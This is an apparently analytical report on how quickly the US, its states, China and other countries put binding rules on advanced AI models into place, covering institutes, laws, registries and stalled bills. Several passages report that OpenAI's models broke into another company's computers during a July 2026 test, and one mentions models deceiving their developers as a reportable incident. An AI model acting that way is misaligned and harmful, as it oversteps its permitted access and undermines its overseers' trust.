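On 30 October 2023, President Biden signed an executive order on AI, an instruction to the federal government that needs no vote in Congress. Two days later, on the first day of the British summit, his administration announced a US AI Safety Institute. The Commerce Department placed it inside NIST, the standards agency that had published its voluntary AI framework in January 2023.

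| Date | Event | Full months since the order |
|---|---|---|
| 30 October 2023 | Biden signs the order | 0 |
| 1 November 2023 | His administration announces the institute | 0 |
| February 2024 | The institute gets a director, Elizabeth Kelly | 3 |
| 29 August 2024 | OpenAI and Anthropic agree to give it access to models | 9 |
| November 2024 | It publishes a pre-release test with the British institute | 12 |
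| 20 January 2025 | President Trump revokes the order | 14 |
| 3 June 2025 | The Commerce Department renames the institute | 19 |
| By 12 October 2026 | The department has renamed it again | 35 |

The date of the testing agreements comes from the online wiki EA Crux Project.

Biden's order also required any developer training a model with more than 10^26 computing operations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros) to report its safety tests to the Commerce Department. This duty took effect about three months after Biden signed the order, whereas the EU took 51 months from proposing the AI Act to placing duties on comparable models. The US moved faster because the order used an existing law, the Defense Production Act, which Congress passed in 1950 and which lets the president demand information from industry for national defence.

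Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, before the Commerce Department had finished the permanent reporting rule it proposed in September 2024. The federal government had reached "empowered" and lost it within about 15 months.

### Three names in three years

The institute survived the revocation because the Commerce Department had set it up and could keep it going. In June 2025 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI. In *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, written for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, MacKenzie welcomed the continuation of the core mission under a new name as a sign of support from both parties. The centre did go on testing advanced models much as it had under Biden, according to two sources quoted in Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency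 we need*.

The centre's duties did change. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the centre's current web page, still lists voluntary testing agreements and evaluations of cyber, biological and chemical risks. But it also gives the centre the task of guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments, which is closer to trade negotiation than to laboratory work.

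In April 2026 the White House removed the centre's new head, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, after four days. His replacement, Chris Fall, resigned after three months (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*), and the head of NIST became acting director. In May the Commerce Department took down a web page about testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI, without explanation.

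According to Transformer, in June the administration also stopped the centre from publishing its assessments. But the NIST page features an assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released on 16 June, so the halt either came later than that or mostly affected reports on American models. In August, members of Congress began asking about the missing reports.

The third name seems to have come from an order Trump signed on 29 September. It told agencies to use "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" in official communications, according to the text in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*. Within two weeks, news reports were calling the body the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI.

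A change in who supervises the centre matters more than a change in its name. On 12 October CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relayed a report that the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House. Two former government officials told the Associated Press that by November officials at the centre had been asked to report informally to a White House office (*Staff at the US center for AI safety*, ABC News, 2026). Critics fear that the administration could soften the centre's findings to please the industry. Others think that being closer to the president could bring the centre influence and money. Both could happen, and outsiders will struggle to tell what has happened if the centre publishes nothing.

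The centre receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's budget according to ABC News. Transformer reported that the British institute had almost six times the funding and more than three times the staff. The British institute has over 100 technical staff, so the American centre has only a few dozen if the same ratio applies to technical staff. Transformer nevertheless rates the American centre's technical talent among the strongest in Washington.

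### Power elsewhere in the government

No company or federal agency is legally required to listen to the centre. In mid-2026 the administration restricted Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models through export controls, which regulate what companies may send or supply to foreigners. It also delayed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 before approving it. According to Transformer, the centre had apparently tested the restricted Anthropic model days before it went offline, but its evaluation seems to have had little influence on the outcome, which depended more on a contest among the president's advisers.

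This complicates the lead-time argument. The US government took a model offline using powers it already had, at a time when the EU's AI Office could not yet enforce its rules on such models. A sceptic could fairly conclude that a determined government with export-control law does not need a dedicated AI regulator. But companies cannot plan around decisions that depend on who has influence with the president, and if the testers have no say, the government could as easily block a safe model as miss a dangerous one. The export controls show that the government can act quickly, but they are much weaker evidence that it can choose the right model to block.

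On 25 June 2026 the House science committee advanced a bill by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, that would establish the centre in law and authorise its funding, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). A statute would fix the centre's mission until Congress changed it, but it would not guarantee money, which Congress grants separately, or ensure that a president appointed a good director.

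Britain's institute has no statute either, yet its budget grew after a change of government in 2024. So the lack of a law does not by itself explain what happened to the American centre, though it made the centre easier to change. An order or a department can create such a body in days, and the next administration can redirect it just as fast, so the centre's record depends on who has held office. This also reduces the value of starting early, because later governments have years to neglect a testing body built well ahead of the danger.

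NIST founded a consortium of outside organisations alongside the institute in 2024, and it grew to about 280 members without publishing records of its meetings or results. FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* reports that in 2026, more than two years after the launch, NIST renamed the consortium, dropping "safety", asked existing members to sign an amended agreement and began recruiting again.

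### California

California's first attempt to regulate advanced models, SB 1047, was introduced in the legislature in February 2024. The bill would have required developers of the largest models to write safety plans and keep the ability to shut a model down. From January 2026 they would also have needed independent auditors. Both chambers passed it, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September, objecting that its rules depended on a model's size and cost, not on how people used it.

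Newsom then asked a group of academics for advice, and their June 2025 report influenced a narrower bill, SB 53. Scott Wiener, the state senator behind both bills, had introduced SB 53 that January to protect whistleblowers and provide public computing power, and he added the main safety duties in July. Newsom signed the bill in September, and it took effect on 1 January 2026.

Depending on the starting point, California took 23 calendar months (from SB 1047), 12 (from SB 53) or 6 (from the July amendments). The first figure is the fairest measure of how long the state needed, because the arguments over SB 1047 laid much of the groundwork for SB 53. The veto also blocked a requirement for independent audits, which SB 53 did not restore. California passed separate laws on AI audits in 2026.

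SB 53 requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, usually within 15 days. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for each violation. The law could take effect three months after Newsom signed it, probably mainly because both offices already existed. The attorney general runs a department with thousands of employees, and the emergency office already took reports of chemical spills and other accidents.

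The law requires little technical work from those offices, because the companies assess their own models. Its definition of a critical safety incident is narrow, mostly covering events that cause death, injury or catastrophic harm, along with some cases of a model deceiving its developer outside a test. Companies may therefore not have to report a case like the one in July 2026, when OpenAI's models broke into another company's computers during a test and hurt nobody.

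In mid-November 2026 the attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over cybersecurity incidents. The California Attorney General's Office's *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) accuses the company of misleading and endangering the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. The suit came less than 11 months after SB 53 took effect, but it is weak evidence of how quickly the law works. California has long allowed its attorney general to sue companies for unfair or deceptive business practices, so Bonta could have brought much of a case like this without SB 53. OpenAI had also disclosed the Hugging Face break-in on its own, so the suit does not show that the state can find dangers that a company hides. By early December the case was too recent to have produced a judgment.

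### New York, Illinois and the laws that fell away

New York legislators introduced the RAISE Act in March 2025 and passed it that June. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December, after negotiating changes that brought it closer to SB 53. Large developers will have to publish safety plans and report serious incidents within 72 hours. These duties begin on 1 January 2027, 22 calendar months after the bill was introduced.

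The attorney general will enforce the act, and a new office in the Department of Financial Services, which supervises banks and insurers, will oversee developers. The department has long experience of examining companies but much less experience of AI models, so the office will need new specialists. The act's main duties had not begun by early December, so the office had nothing to enforce under them.

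Illinois followed with SB 315, which became law on 6 July 2026. Unlike SB 53 and the RAISE Act, it requires audits, but only from 2028, two years after they would have started under California's vetoed bill.

| Law | Signed | Duty begins | Calendar months between |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | September 2025 | January 2026 | 4 |
| New York, RAISE Act | December 2025 | January 2027 | 13 |
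| Illinois, SB 315 (audits) | July 2026 | 2028 | At least 18 |

Legislators seem to wait longer to apply a law the more it depends on people who don't yet do the job. California gave publication and reporting duties to existing offices. New York is adding an office, and Illinois needs auditors who can examine an advanced AI developer. Three laws are too few to prove the pattern, and other factors, such as lobbying for more time, may explain the delays. But the Illinois wait looks sensible, since an audit by someone who doesn't understand the model is of little use.

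These bills also all became law, which most do not. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a technology trade group, counted 1,134 AI bills in state legislatures in 2025, of which 131, or about one in nine, became law, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Most of the bills it counted had nothing to do with catastrophic risk, but the low share that passed is a reason not to treat 12 or 22 months as the normal time for a state to act.

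Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024, earlier than any of the three, but replaced it before it took effect. The original law dealt with discrimination by AI systems used in areas such as hiring and health care, and was due to take effect on 30 June 2026. Elon Musk's xAI sued to block it on 9 April. Two weeks later the US Justice Department asked to join the case, arguing that the law authorised discrimination, according to National Law Review's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado’s ‘Algorithmic Discrimination’ Law*. On 14 May, before any court had ruled, Governor Jared Polis signed a weaker replacement that relies mainly on giving people notice.

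In Utah, Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative, proposed a bill requiring safety plans, incident reports and whistleblower protections much like California's. It passed a House committee without dissent. A White House office then wrote to the state Senate's majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill, which died in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

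### Federal attempts to override the states

Congress can pre-empt state laws, which means replacing or blocking them with a federal statute. Republicans have tried to do this for AI since 2025, mostly without a federal safety law to replace the state ones.

- On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill.
- That November Republican lawmakers tried again, as Quinlan (2025), in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*, reported.
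- On 11 December Trump signed an order creating a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws. It also made states with "onerous" laws ineligible for some federal broadband money.
- In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a single, "minimally burdensome" national standard.
- In June a draft bill in the House proposed a three-year freeze on state laws, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).
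- On 1 July the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, sought comments on a statement that federal rules already override conflicting state AI laws.

None of these produced a statute, as Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) points out. Alan Butler, who leads the privacy group EPIC, argues that neither a president nor an agency can cancel state law alone. Courts may agree with him, but the administration did not need a court victory in Utah, where a letter preceded the bill's defeat. In Colorado, the lawsuit probably added to existing doubts about the law. The Justice Department task force existed within a month of Trump's order, according to Mondaq's *Navigating The Emerging Federal-State AI Showdown*. The department could set it up quickly because it already had lawyers.

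People can favour one national law without thinking AI is safe. Matt Schruers, who leads CCIA, says some state laws demand age checks while others restrict keeping the personal information those checks need. He argues that such conflicts fall hardest on small businesses. His group estimates that pre-emption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, but the estimate depends on the group's own assumptions about how much faster firms would adopt AI.

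Fiefia opposes a broad override but would leave catastrophic risks that cross state lines to the federal government. He objected to the three-year freeze because "Three years is a lifetime in AI" (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). The record of the federal centre supports him. OpenAI and Anthropic are both headquartered in California, so SB 53 still binds them when the federal government loses interest. A freeze would have made the country depend on the federal government's attention alone.

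### After the November 2026 elections

Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November 2026, with at least 259 House seats to 173 and 56 Senate seats to 44 (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). The new Congress meets in January 2027. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so Democrats will need at least four Republican votes to pass them. They are also about 30 House votes and 11 Senate votes short of the two-thirds majorities needed to override a presidential veto.

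The main bill on advanced models is the FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte and the Massachusetts Democrat Lori Trahan introduced on 23 July. It covers developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations, the same threshold as Biden's reporting duty. The original text would have barred states from imposing new duties on developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. On 19 November Trahan published an outline that replaces the ban with a "floor", which would override only weaker state laws. The outline also adds audits for AI systems that help build their successors. Obernolte had not accepted the changes by the start of December, and Trahan may go ahead without him.

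A floor would meet one demand in a September letter to Senate leaders from 20 organisations, including Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026). The organisations also want government-set safety standards and compulsory independent audits. Londono (2026), writing for the libertarian Cato Institute, sees the likely veto as useful because it could push Democrats towards light rules that address the main concerns without holding back innovation. But the floor removes much of what industry hoped to gain from a federal law, so a compromise may now be harder to reach. According to *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?* in the National Law Review, many proposals are likely to fail before the 2028 elections, and the state laws are likely to remain the standard that companies follow.

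Democrats can act sooner through hearings and subpoenas. House committee leaders have already asked five AI companies to tell Congress about safety incidents within 48 hours. That is a shorter deadline than New York's, but there is no penalty for missing it. Jones Walker's *AI After The Midterms, Or "What Divided Government Changes For Companies"* (2026) points out that the administration keeps its own tools, including the Justice Department task force and a voluntary framework for advanced models that Trump ordered in June. The companies' September accord with the White House is also voluntary.

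If Congress passes no law on the safety of advanced models before Trump's term ends in January 2029, the country will have gone more than five years without one since Biden's order. State legislatures will probably act first. Democrats took full control of six more states in November, and Fiefia, who won a seat in the Utah Senate, plans to reintroduce his bill in the coming session.

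## China's generative AI rules and algorithm registry

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, has written five main sets of AI rules since 2021 without a legislative vote. It polices online content and data through a central office and local branches. Its rules for generative AI, including chatbots, took effect on 15 August 2023, four months after it published a draft and eight and a half months after OpenAI released ChatGPT.

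| Rules | Public draft | Issued | In effect | Calendar months from draft to effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation algorithms | August 2021 | December 2021 | March 2022 | 7 |
| Synthetic media, including deepfakes | January 2022 | November 2022 | January 2023 | 12 |
| Generative AI services | April 2023 | July 2023 | August 2023 | 4 |
| Labels on AI-generated content | September 2024 | March 2025 | September 2025 | 12 |
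| Human-like interaction services, such as AI companions | December 2025 | April 2026 | July 2026 | 7 |

The recommendation rules cover the algorithms that choose videos, rank search results or assign work to delivery drivers. They let users switch off personalised recommendations and bar companies from charging people unreasonably different prices based on their shopping habits. The synthetic media rules require AI providers to watermark what their systems generate, according to Sheehan's *Tracing the Roots of China’s AI Regulations*.

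Companies had 36 days to prepare for the generative AI rules after the final text was published. They had almost six months for the labelling rules, which required more engineering. Providers must put a visible mark on AI-generated content and a hidden one in the file's metadata. Mondaq's *2025年中国人工智能治理的关键进展* reports that more than 30 companies in Shanghai tested whether they could recognise each other's hidden marks. A national standards committee had published a guide to labelling in August 2023, two years before the duty applied.

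### Why the CAC could move quickly

The CAC's rules fill in the details of laws that China's legislature, the National People's Congress, or its Standing Committee had already passed. The rules on recommendation algorithms and on generative AI are both based partly on the Cybersecurity Law of 2016 and two laws of 2021, on data security and personal information. The CAC published its draft on recommendation algorithms a week after the Standing Committee passed the personal information law.

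The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) adopted both sets of rules at internal meetings, whereas in the EU Parliament and the Council adopt laws. The CAC adopted the recommendation rules on 16 November 2021, 51 days after the public consultation closed. It adopted the generative AI rules on 23 May 2023, the same month their consultation closed, according to its *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023). Publishing the generative AI rules took another seven weeks, presumably because six other agencies had to approve the text.

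A drawback of this route is that an agency's own rules can carry only modest penalties. Fines in the recommendation rules run from 10,000 to 100,000 yuan, or about $1,400 to $14,000. The generative AI rules contain no fines of their own. They refer to the penalties in existing laws and otherwise let officials issue warnings, order corrections and suspend a service. For a large company, suspension is a much more serious threat than the fine. Officials can also have foreign services that break the rules blocked, so they can keep a foreign chatbot out of China without its developer's cooperation.

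### Restarting the clock

The durations are much longer if measured from when the legislature passed the laws behind the rules. It passed the first of the three main laws in November 2016 and the last in August 2021.

| Rules | Months to effect, from public draft | From August 2021 | From November 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation algorithms | 7 | 7 | 64 |
| Synthetic media | 12 | 17 | 74 |
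| Generative AI services | 4 | 24 | 81 |
| Labels on AI-generated content | 12 | 49 | 106 |
| Human-like interaction services | 7 | 59 | 116 |

The last column exaggerates the lead time. Nobody in 2016 had decided to regulate AI companions, and the rules on them came late mainly because the products did. The table is a fairer guide to what a country with no such laws and no internet regulator would have to do to match the four months. It would have to pass at least one broad law and set up an agency before the agency could start drafting.

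Most rich countries already have privacy laws and regulators to enforce them, which could shorten the lead time, but few of those regulators can create duties this broad on their own authority. Britain's Ofcom had staff and money for online safety but could not compel anyone until Parliament had legislated.

The development of China's deepfake rules could also be timed from the first official concerns. The Carnegie Endowment (2024), an American think tank, describes how concern about face-swap videos spread through the Chinese bureaucracy between 2017 and 2020, while regulators took stopgap measures and asked policy analysts and technical bodies to explore options. Counted from 2017, the synthetic media rules took at least five years, with formal rule-making taking up only the last 12 months. The generative AI rules did not take as long after ChatGPT, partly because the CAC had already settled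 how to regulate synthetic media.

### How the generative AI draft changed

The CAC's April 2023 draft was much stricter than the text it issued in July. Translations of the two versions, DigiChina's *Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Draft for Comment)* (2023) and AGORA's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), show the main differences.

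| Subject | April draft | July text |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | What a system generates must be true and accurate | Providers must take effective measures to make it more accurate and reliable |
| Forbidden output | Providers must retrain the model within three months to prevent a repeat | Providers must stop it, remove it and correct the model, with no fixed deadline |
| Research | The rules cover research and development | The rules exempt systems not offered to the public |
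| Fines | 10,000 to 100,000 yuan | Whatever existing laws provide |

The first of these changes made the duty possible to meet, since no developer could have guaranteed that everything its language model produced was true. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2023) notes that the final text also gives "equal importance to development and security". Conventus Law (2023) calls the approach friendlier to the industry than the draft.

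The changes suggest that a short consultation can still correct bad rules. They also help explain the speed, because the CAC could drop a difficult requirement faster than it could work out how companies should meet it. The CAC also added "interim" to the title, which left room to tighten the rules later, but the text was still in force in late 2026.

### The missing AI law

China has moved much more slowly on AI rules that need its legislature's approval. In June 2023 the State Council, China's cabinet, listed an AI law among the bills it planned to submit. Forty-two months later, China still has no such law. The EU took less time to go from proposing the AI Act to putting it into force.

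Officials repeatedly promised during 2026 to speed up work on a comprehensive AI law. In March, the Standing Committee's annual report planned only further research on AI legislation, according to Cao and Jiang (2026), in *Emerging sectors in legislative focus*. In May the State Council promised to accelerate comprehensive legislation, but none of the 14 bills it planned to submit that year was an AI law, according to the list in the National Law Review's *China's 2026 Legislative Work Plan* (2026). On 3 November Wang Ruomeng, an official at the state planning agency, again promised faster work on a comprehensive law, the Chinese business outlet Caixin reported. Three days later the Standing Committee voted on AI, but only to ratify an agreement setting up a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, according to Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026).

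In October 2025 the legislature made one smaller change, adding an article on AI to the Cybersecurity Law. The article supports AI development and calls for attention to ethics and to monitoring and assessing risks. The revised law took effect on 1 January 2026.

Because the CAC's rules already bind companies, the government can wait. The delay matters more for anything an agency cannot do alone, such as setting large fines specifically for AI developers. The delay is also a reason not to assume that China's political system is fast in general, since the quick rules all came from an agency using powers it already had.

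### How the registry works

The recommendation rules created an algorithm registry. Companies must file if their services have "public opinion properties" or "social mobilization capabilities", which in plain terms means that the services could influence what many people think or get them to act together. The procedure, in DigiChina's *Internet Information Service Algorithmic Recommendation Management Provisions* (2022), has four steps:

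1. Within 10 working days of launching the service, the company files its name, the type of algorithm, what it is for, a report assessing the algorithm itself, and the information it intends to make public.
2. The CAC's central or local office checks whether the papers are complete.
3. Within 30 working days, or about six weeks, the office either grants the filing or explains its refusal.
4. The office publishes the filing, and the company displays its number on its website or app.

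These companies must also carry out a security assessment. The generative AI rules added the same two duties for services that could influence public opinion, but the process became stricter in practice. According to Briefly's *Thousands of Companies Are Driving China's AI Boom*, developers explain how their products avoid 31 categories of risk. A developer files with its local CAC office, which forwards the application to the central CAC for final approval. It must do this before launch, whereas the original rules allowed it to file afterwards.

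Scholars disagree about whether this amounts to a licence. ChinaTalk's *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics* contrasts two views. Angela Huyue Zhang reports lawyers' observations that many firms now only register their assessments with local offices, while Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment writes that regulators began treating registration more like licensing. Both may be right about different companies, because a company that offers its own model to the public goes through the national procedure, while one whose app uses a model already on the list registers locally.

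The number of generative AI services on the national list has grown quickly:

| Date | Services filed nationally | Apps registered locally |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2025 | 748 | 435 |
| End of August 2026 | 1,112 | 731 |
| End of October 2026 | 1,245 | 955 |

The 2025 figures come from MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) and the others from ABC Color's *China eleva a 1.245 los servicios de IA generativa registrados* (2026). They count services and apps, not models or developers, and the algorithm registry is a separate list. The CAC is adding services faster, with 48 added in January and February 2026 and 133 in September and October.

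The 2023 rules set no deadline of their own for approving a generative AI service, so it is harder to establish how long companies wait. Apple's AI features for Chinese iPhones completed their filing on 8 July 2026, according to etnet's *蘋果多款國行版iPhone新增大模型備案編號* (2026), and their filing number contains the digits 20250616. If those digits are the date Apple applied, approval took almost 13 months. Apple is a foreign company offering a new kind of service that runs on the phone, so most Chinese developers probably wait much less. The number for Alibaba's Qwen model contains 20230901, which suggests that the CAC was handling applications about two weeks after the rules took effect.

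In June 2025, 26 months after the draft generative AI rules, the CAC's Shanghai office summoned the operator of Zhumengdao, an AI companion app whose characters had produced vulgar content. There may have been earlier enforcement cases. By then, Shanghai platforms and AI services acting under the office's guidance had removed more than 820,000 items and taken down over 2,700 custom chatbots.

### Content or dangerous capabilities

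The generative AI rules begin their list of duties with "Core Socialist Values" and ban content that incites subversion or separatism. Other duties cover discrimination, intellectual property, privacy and accuracy. Official guidance on emergencies, issued in September 2025, also emphasizes socialist values, listing gross violations of them as serious events alongside large data leaks. A provider must report such an event at once if, for instance, it happens five times in 24 hours or affects more than 10,000 users.

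None of these duties would require a developer to find out whether its model could help someone make a biological weapon. The rules also exempt systems not offered to the public, including models still in the laboratory. If a Chinese developer's unreleased model broke into another company's computers during a test, as OpenAI's models did in July 2026, other laws might cover the break-in, but the generative AI rules would not have required anyone to assess the model beforehand.

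Some newer measures come closer to regulating capabilities. In August 2025 several ministries published draft rules on ethics reviews that would require a second review by outside experts for listed types of AI research, including highly autonomous decision-making systems. In October 2026 the commerce and science ministries proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some models and AI agents, but according to UDN's *DeepSeek和MiniMax 完成AI模型出海登記*, their purpose is to keep strategically important technology from moving abroad. Such controls could slow the spread of a dangerous model to other countries without making it safer in China.

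The best argument for the registry is that it gives the government a checkpoint before release, which Britain and the United States lack. Officials can already demand explanations of a model's training data and algorithms. A regulator that can refuse a politically unreliable chatbot could refuse a dangerous model. The Cyberspace Administration of China could add a question about biological weapons to its assessment within months.

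It would then need people able to judge the answer. *What China's Algorithm Registry Reveals about AI Governance* (Sheehan and Du, 2022) asked whether regulators could gain meaningful insight into how algorithms work, which is harder for a general-purpose model than for a video feed. Censors can recognise forbidden opinions in a chatbot's replies with skills the CAC has had for years. Recognising a workable laboratory protocol for a virus takes a biologist. Britain's institute had been testing models for a year before it published its first findings from a pre-release test. So far, China's speed has mostly led to control of content, because the CAC already knew how to do that.

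## National AI laws that stalled or moved slowly

Canada, Brazil and Britain all promised broad, binding AI laws between 2022 and 2024, but none had one in force by early December 2026. South Korea took more than four years to pass an AI law. Japan passed one in three months, but it carries no penalties.

| Country | Clock starts | Position in early December 2026 | Calendar months | Where it stuck |
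|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | Bill, June 2022 | Died in January 2025 | 31 | Committee, in the privacy half of the same bill |
| Brazil | Bill, May 2023 | Passed the Senate, not the Chamber of Deputies | 43 so far | Committee opinion never filed |
| Britain | Promise, July 2024 | No bill published | 29 so far | Before drafting became public |
| South Korea | First bills, 2020 | Passed December 2024, in force January 2026 | At least 48 to passage | First set of bills lapsed with the old parliament |
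| Japan | Bill, February 2025 | Passed May 2025 | 3 | Nowhere |

### Canada

On 16 June 2022 the Canadian government tabled Bill C-27, which would have enacted three laws. One would have replaced the country's rules on how companies handle personal data, and another would have set up a tribunal to hear privacy appeals. The third, the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (AIDA), would have made companies assess and reduce the risks of "high-impact" AI systems, with fines of up to C$25 million or 5 per cent of worldwide revenue for the worst offences.

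The bill left the definition of a high-impact system to later regulations, which the government expected to take at least two years after the bill became law. Businesses could not tell whether the law would cover them, and campaigners objected that the industry ministry would both promote AI companies and regulate them. In autumn 2023, more than a year after introducing the bill, the industry minister proposed long amendments that listed the high-impact uses and added duties for general-purpose systems.

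A House of Commons committee then examined the bill clause by clause and got stuck on the privacy sections, especially the tribunal. It had not finished when Prime Minister Justin Trudeau, who had just announced his resignation, prorogued Parliament on 6 January 2025. This ended the parliamentary session, and the government's unfinished bills, including this one, lapsed.

Trudeau's decision to prorogue Parliament ended the bill, but the committee had already held it for about 20 months, so prorogation does little to explain why it moved so slowly. Bundling AI rules with privacy reform explains more, because an argument about a privacy tribunal held up the AI rules too. Still, AIDA might not have passed alone. The government was still rewriting it 16 months after publication, and some critics wanted to split the bill so that the AI half would stop delaying the privacy half.

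### Brazil

Brazil's Senate passed bill 2338 in December 2024, but two years later the lower house, the Chamber of Deputies, had not voted on it. The bill sorts AI systems by risk and sets different rules for each level (Brasil de Fato, *Senado aprova PL da inteligência artificial*, 2024). It would also make developers pay for protected content they use to train AI, according to The Rio Times' *Brazil's AI Bill and News Copyright* (2026).

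Rodrigo Pacheco, then president of Brazil's Senate, introduced the AI bill in May 2023. The Senate committee voted on it a year later than planned, after receiving nearly 200 amendments, according to Congresso em Foco's *Comissão do Senado vota regulação da inteligência artificial nesta terça*. Once the parties had reached a deal, the Senate finished within days. Senado Federal's *Projeto de Lei n° 2338, de 2023* (2023), the Senate's official record, shows the committee finishing on 5 December 2024 and the full Senate on 10 December.

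The Chamber has been much slower:

- On 17 March 2025 it recorded receiving the bill, three months after the Senate vote.
- In April its president, Hugo Motta, set up a special committee (Câmara dos Deputados' *Ato da Presidência* (2025)).
- On 20 May Aguinaldo Ribeiro became the rapporteur, the deputy who drafts the committee's opinion.
- A week later the committee planned hearings from June to September (Comissão Especial do PL 2338/2023's *Plano de Trabalho* (2025)).
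- On 9 June 2026 Motta ruled out a vote that week because Ribeiro had not finished, as Brasil 247's *Motta adia votação da regulamentação da IA e aguarda acordo com Senado* reported.
- By mid-July Congress had put the vote off until after the October elections, according to Startupi's *Congresso adia fechamento do Marco Legal e IA habitará no limbo legal* (2026).
- On 5 November the Chamber's website still showed no opinion and no date for a vote.

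The hearings were supposed to end in September 2025, more than a year before Ribeiro's opinion. TNOnline's *Trancamento da pauta na Câmara e falta de acordo com Senado* gives several reasons for the June delay. The government had attached constitutional urgency to a separate bill to end the six-day working week, and this had blocked the Chamber's agenda since 30 May. Luísa Canziani, who chairs the special committee, said the Chamber and the Senate had also not reached agreement on the AI bill. Party leaders disagreed about whether to add a special tax regime for data centres, which the Chamber had passed in its own bill but which had then stalled in the Senate.

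The lack of an agreement with the Senate is a serious problem because any change the deputies make sends the bill back there. The blocked agenda and the data-centre taxes had little to do with the AI bill's requirements, and even a one-page AI law would have faced the same blocked agenda that June.

Industry opposition is harder to document. The columnist Leitão (2026), in *Após agro, Bíblia e bala, Congresso ganha a bancada das big techs*, describes a well-organised group of deputies, aligned with the large technology platforms, that has delayed both the AI bill and a bill on competition in digital markets. He names Nikolas Ferreira, who says he is defending freedom of expression. The group publicly celebrated when the competition bill came off the agenda in February and again in November, so its part in that delay is clear. The AI bill never reached a scheduled floor vote that the group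 could block. The group may have influenced Ribeiro's drafting, but he could also be late as rapporteur because the two chambers and some 40 attached bills are hard to reconcile.

Most of the law would take effect 730 days after publication. If the Chamber had approved the Senate's text unchanged in December 2026, most duties would have begun around December 2028, 67 months after Pacheco introduced the bill. Counting from Pacheco's bill also understates how long Brazil has taken. The Senate vote that passed it disposed of seven other AI bills, according to Senado Federal, and two of them dated from 2019.

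### Britain

Britain has not reached even the first milestone, "proposed". In July 2024 the new Labour government used the King's Speech, which sets out its plans for Parliament, to promise legislation placing "requirements on those working to develop the most powerful artificial intelligence models". Ministers were expected to have a draft bill ready by the end of that year, and later promised a consultation. Neither had appeared by spring 2026, according to an opinion article in Computer Weekly, *The upcoming King's Speech* (2026). The 2026 King's Speech did not include a dedicated AI bill either, according to Mondaq's *King's Speech 2026* (2026).

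In February 2025 the Guardian reported, citing Labour sources, that ministers had delayed the bill to stay aligned with the Trump administration. Ministers have since given other reasons. *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) reports that Narayan, the AI minister, said at the Labour Party's 2026 conference that he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". He argued that copyright law already made it illegal to develop an advanced language model in Britain. John Buyers, a partner at the law firm CMS, said this was an overstatement, because a developer who trains on unlicensed material risks a lawsuit but doesn't break a ban. Narayan's argument would be weak even if he were right about copyright, because British hospitals, banks and ministries use models that American companies train elsewhere.

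By 12 October Narayan sounded more willing to legislate. "We will legislate wherever necessary," he said in the speech published as Narayan (2026), *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*. He argued that laws need expert institutions, recalling that Britain's early laws to protect children in factories achieved little because the state could not enforce them, until it appointed four inspectors for thousands of mills in 1833. For advanced AI, Britain has expert testers but no law for anyone to enforce.

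Some in Parliament have tried to move faster than the government. On 8 September 2026 the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill to ban the development of artificial superintelligence, and more than 70 MPs and peers asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support it (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). The government opposed the bill, and Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* notes that such backbench bills rarely become law. On 18 November the Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published *Guardrails for growth* (2026), which lists ten gaps in the country's safeguards, including the lack of any duty to report incidents. The committee wants a government bill in the next session.

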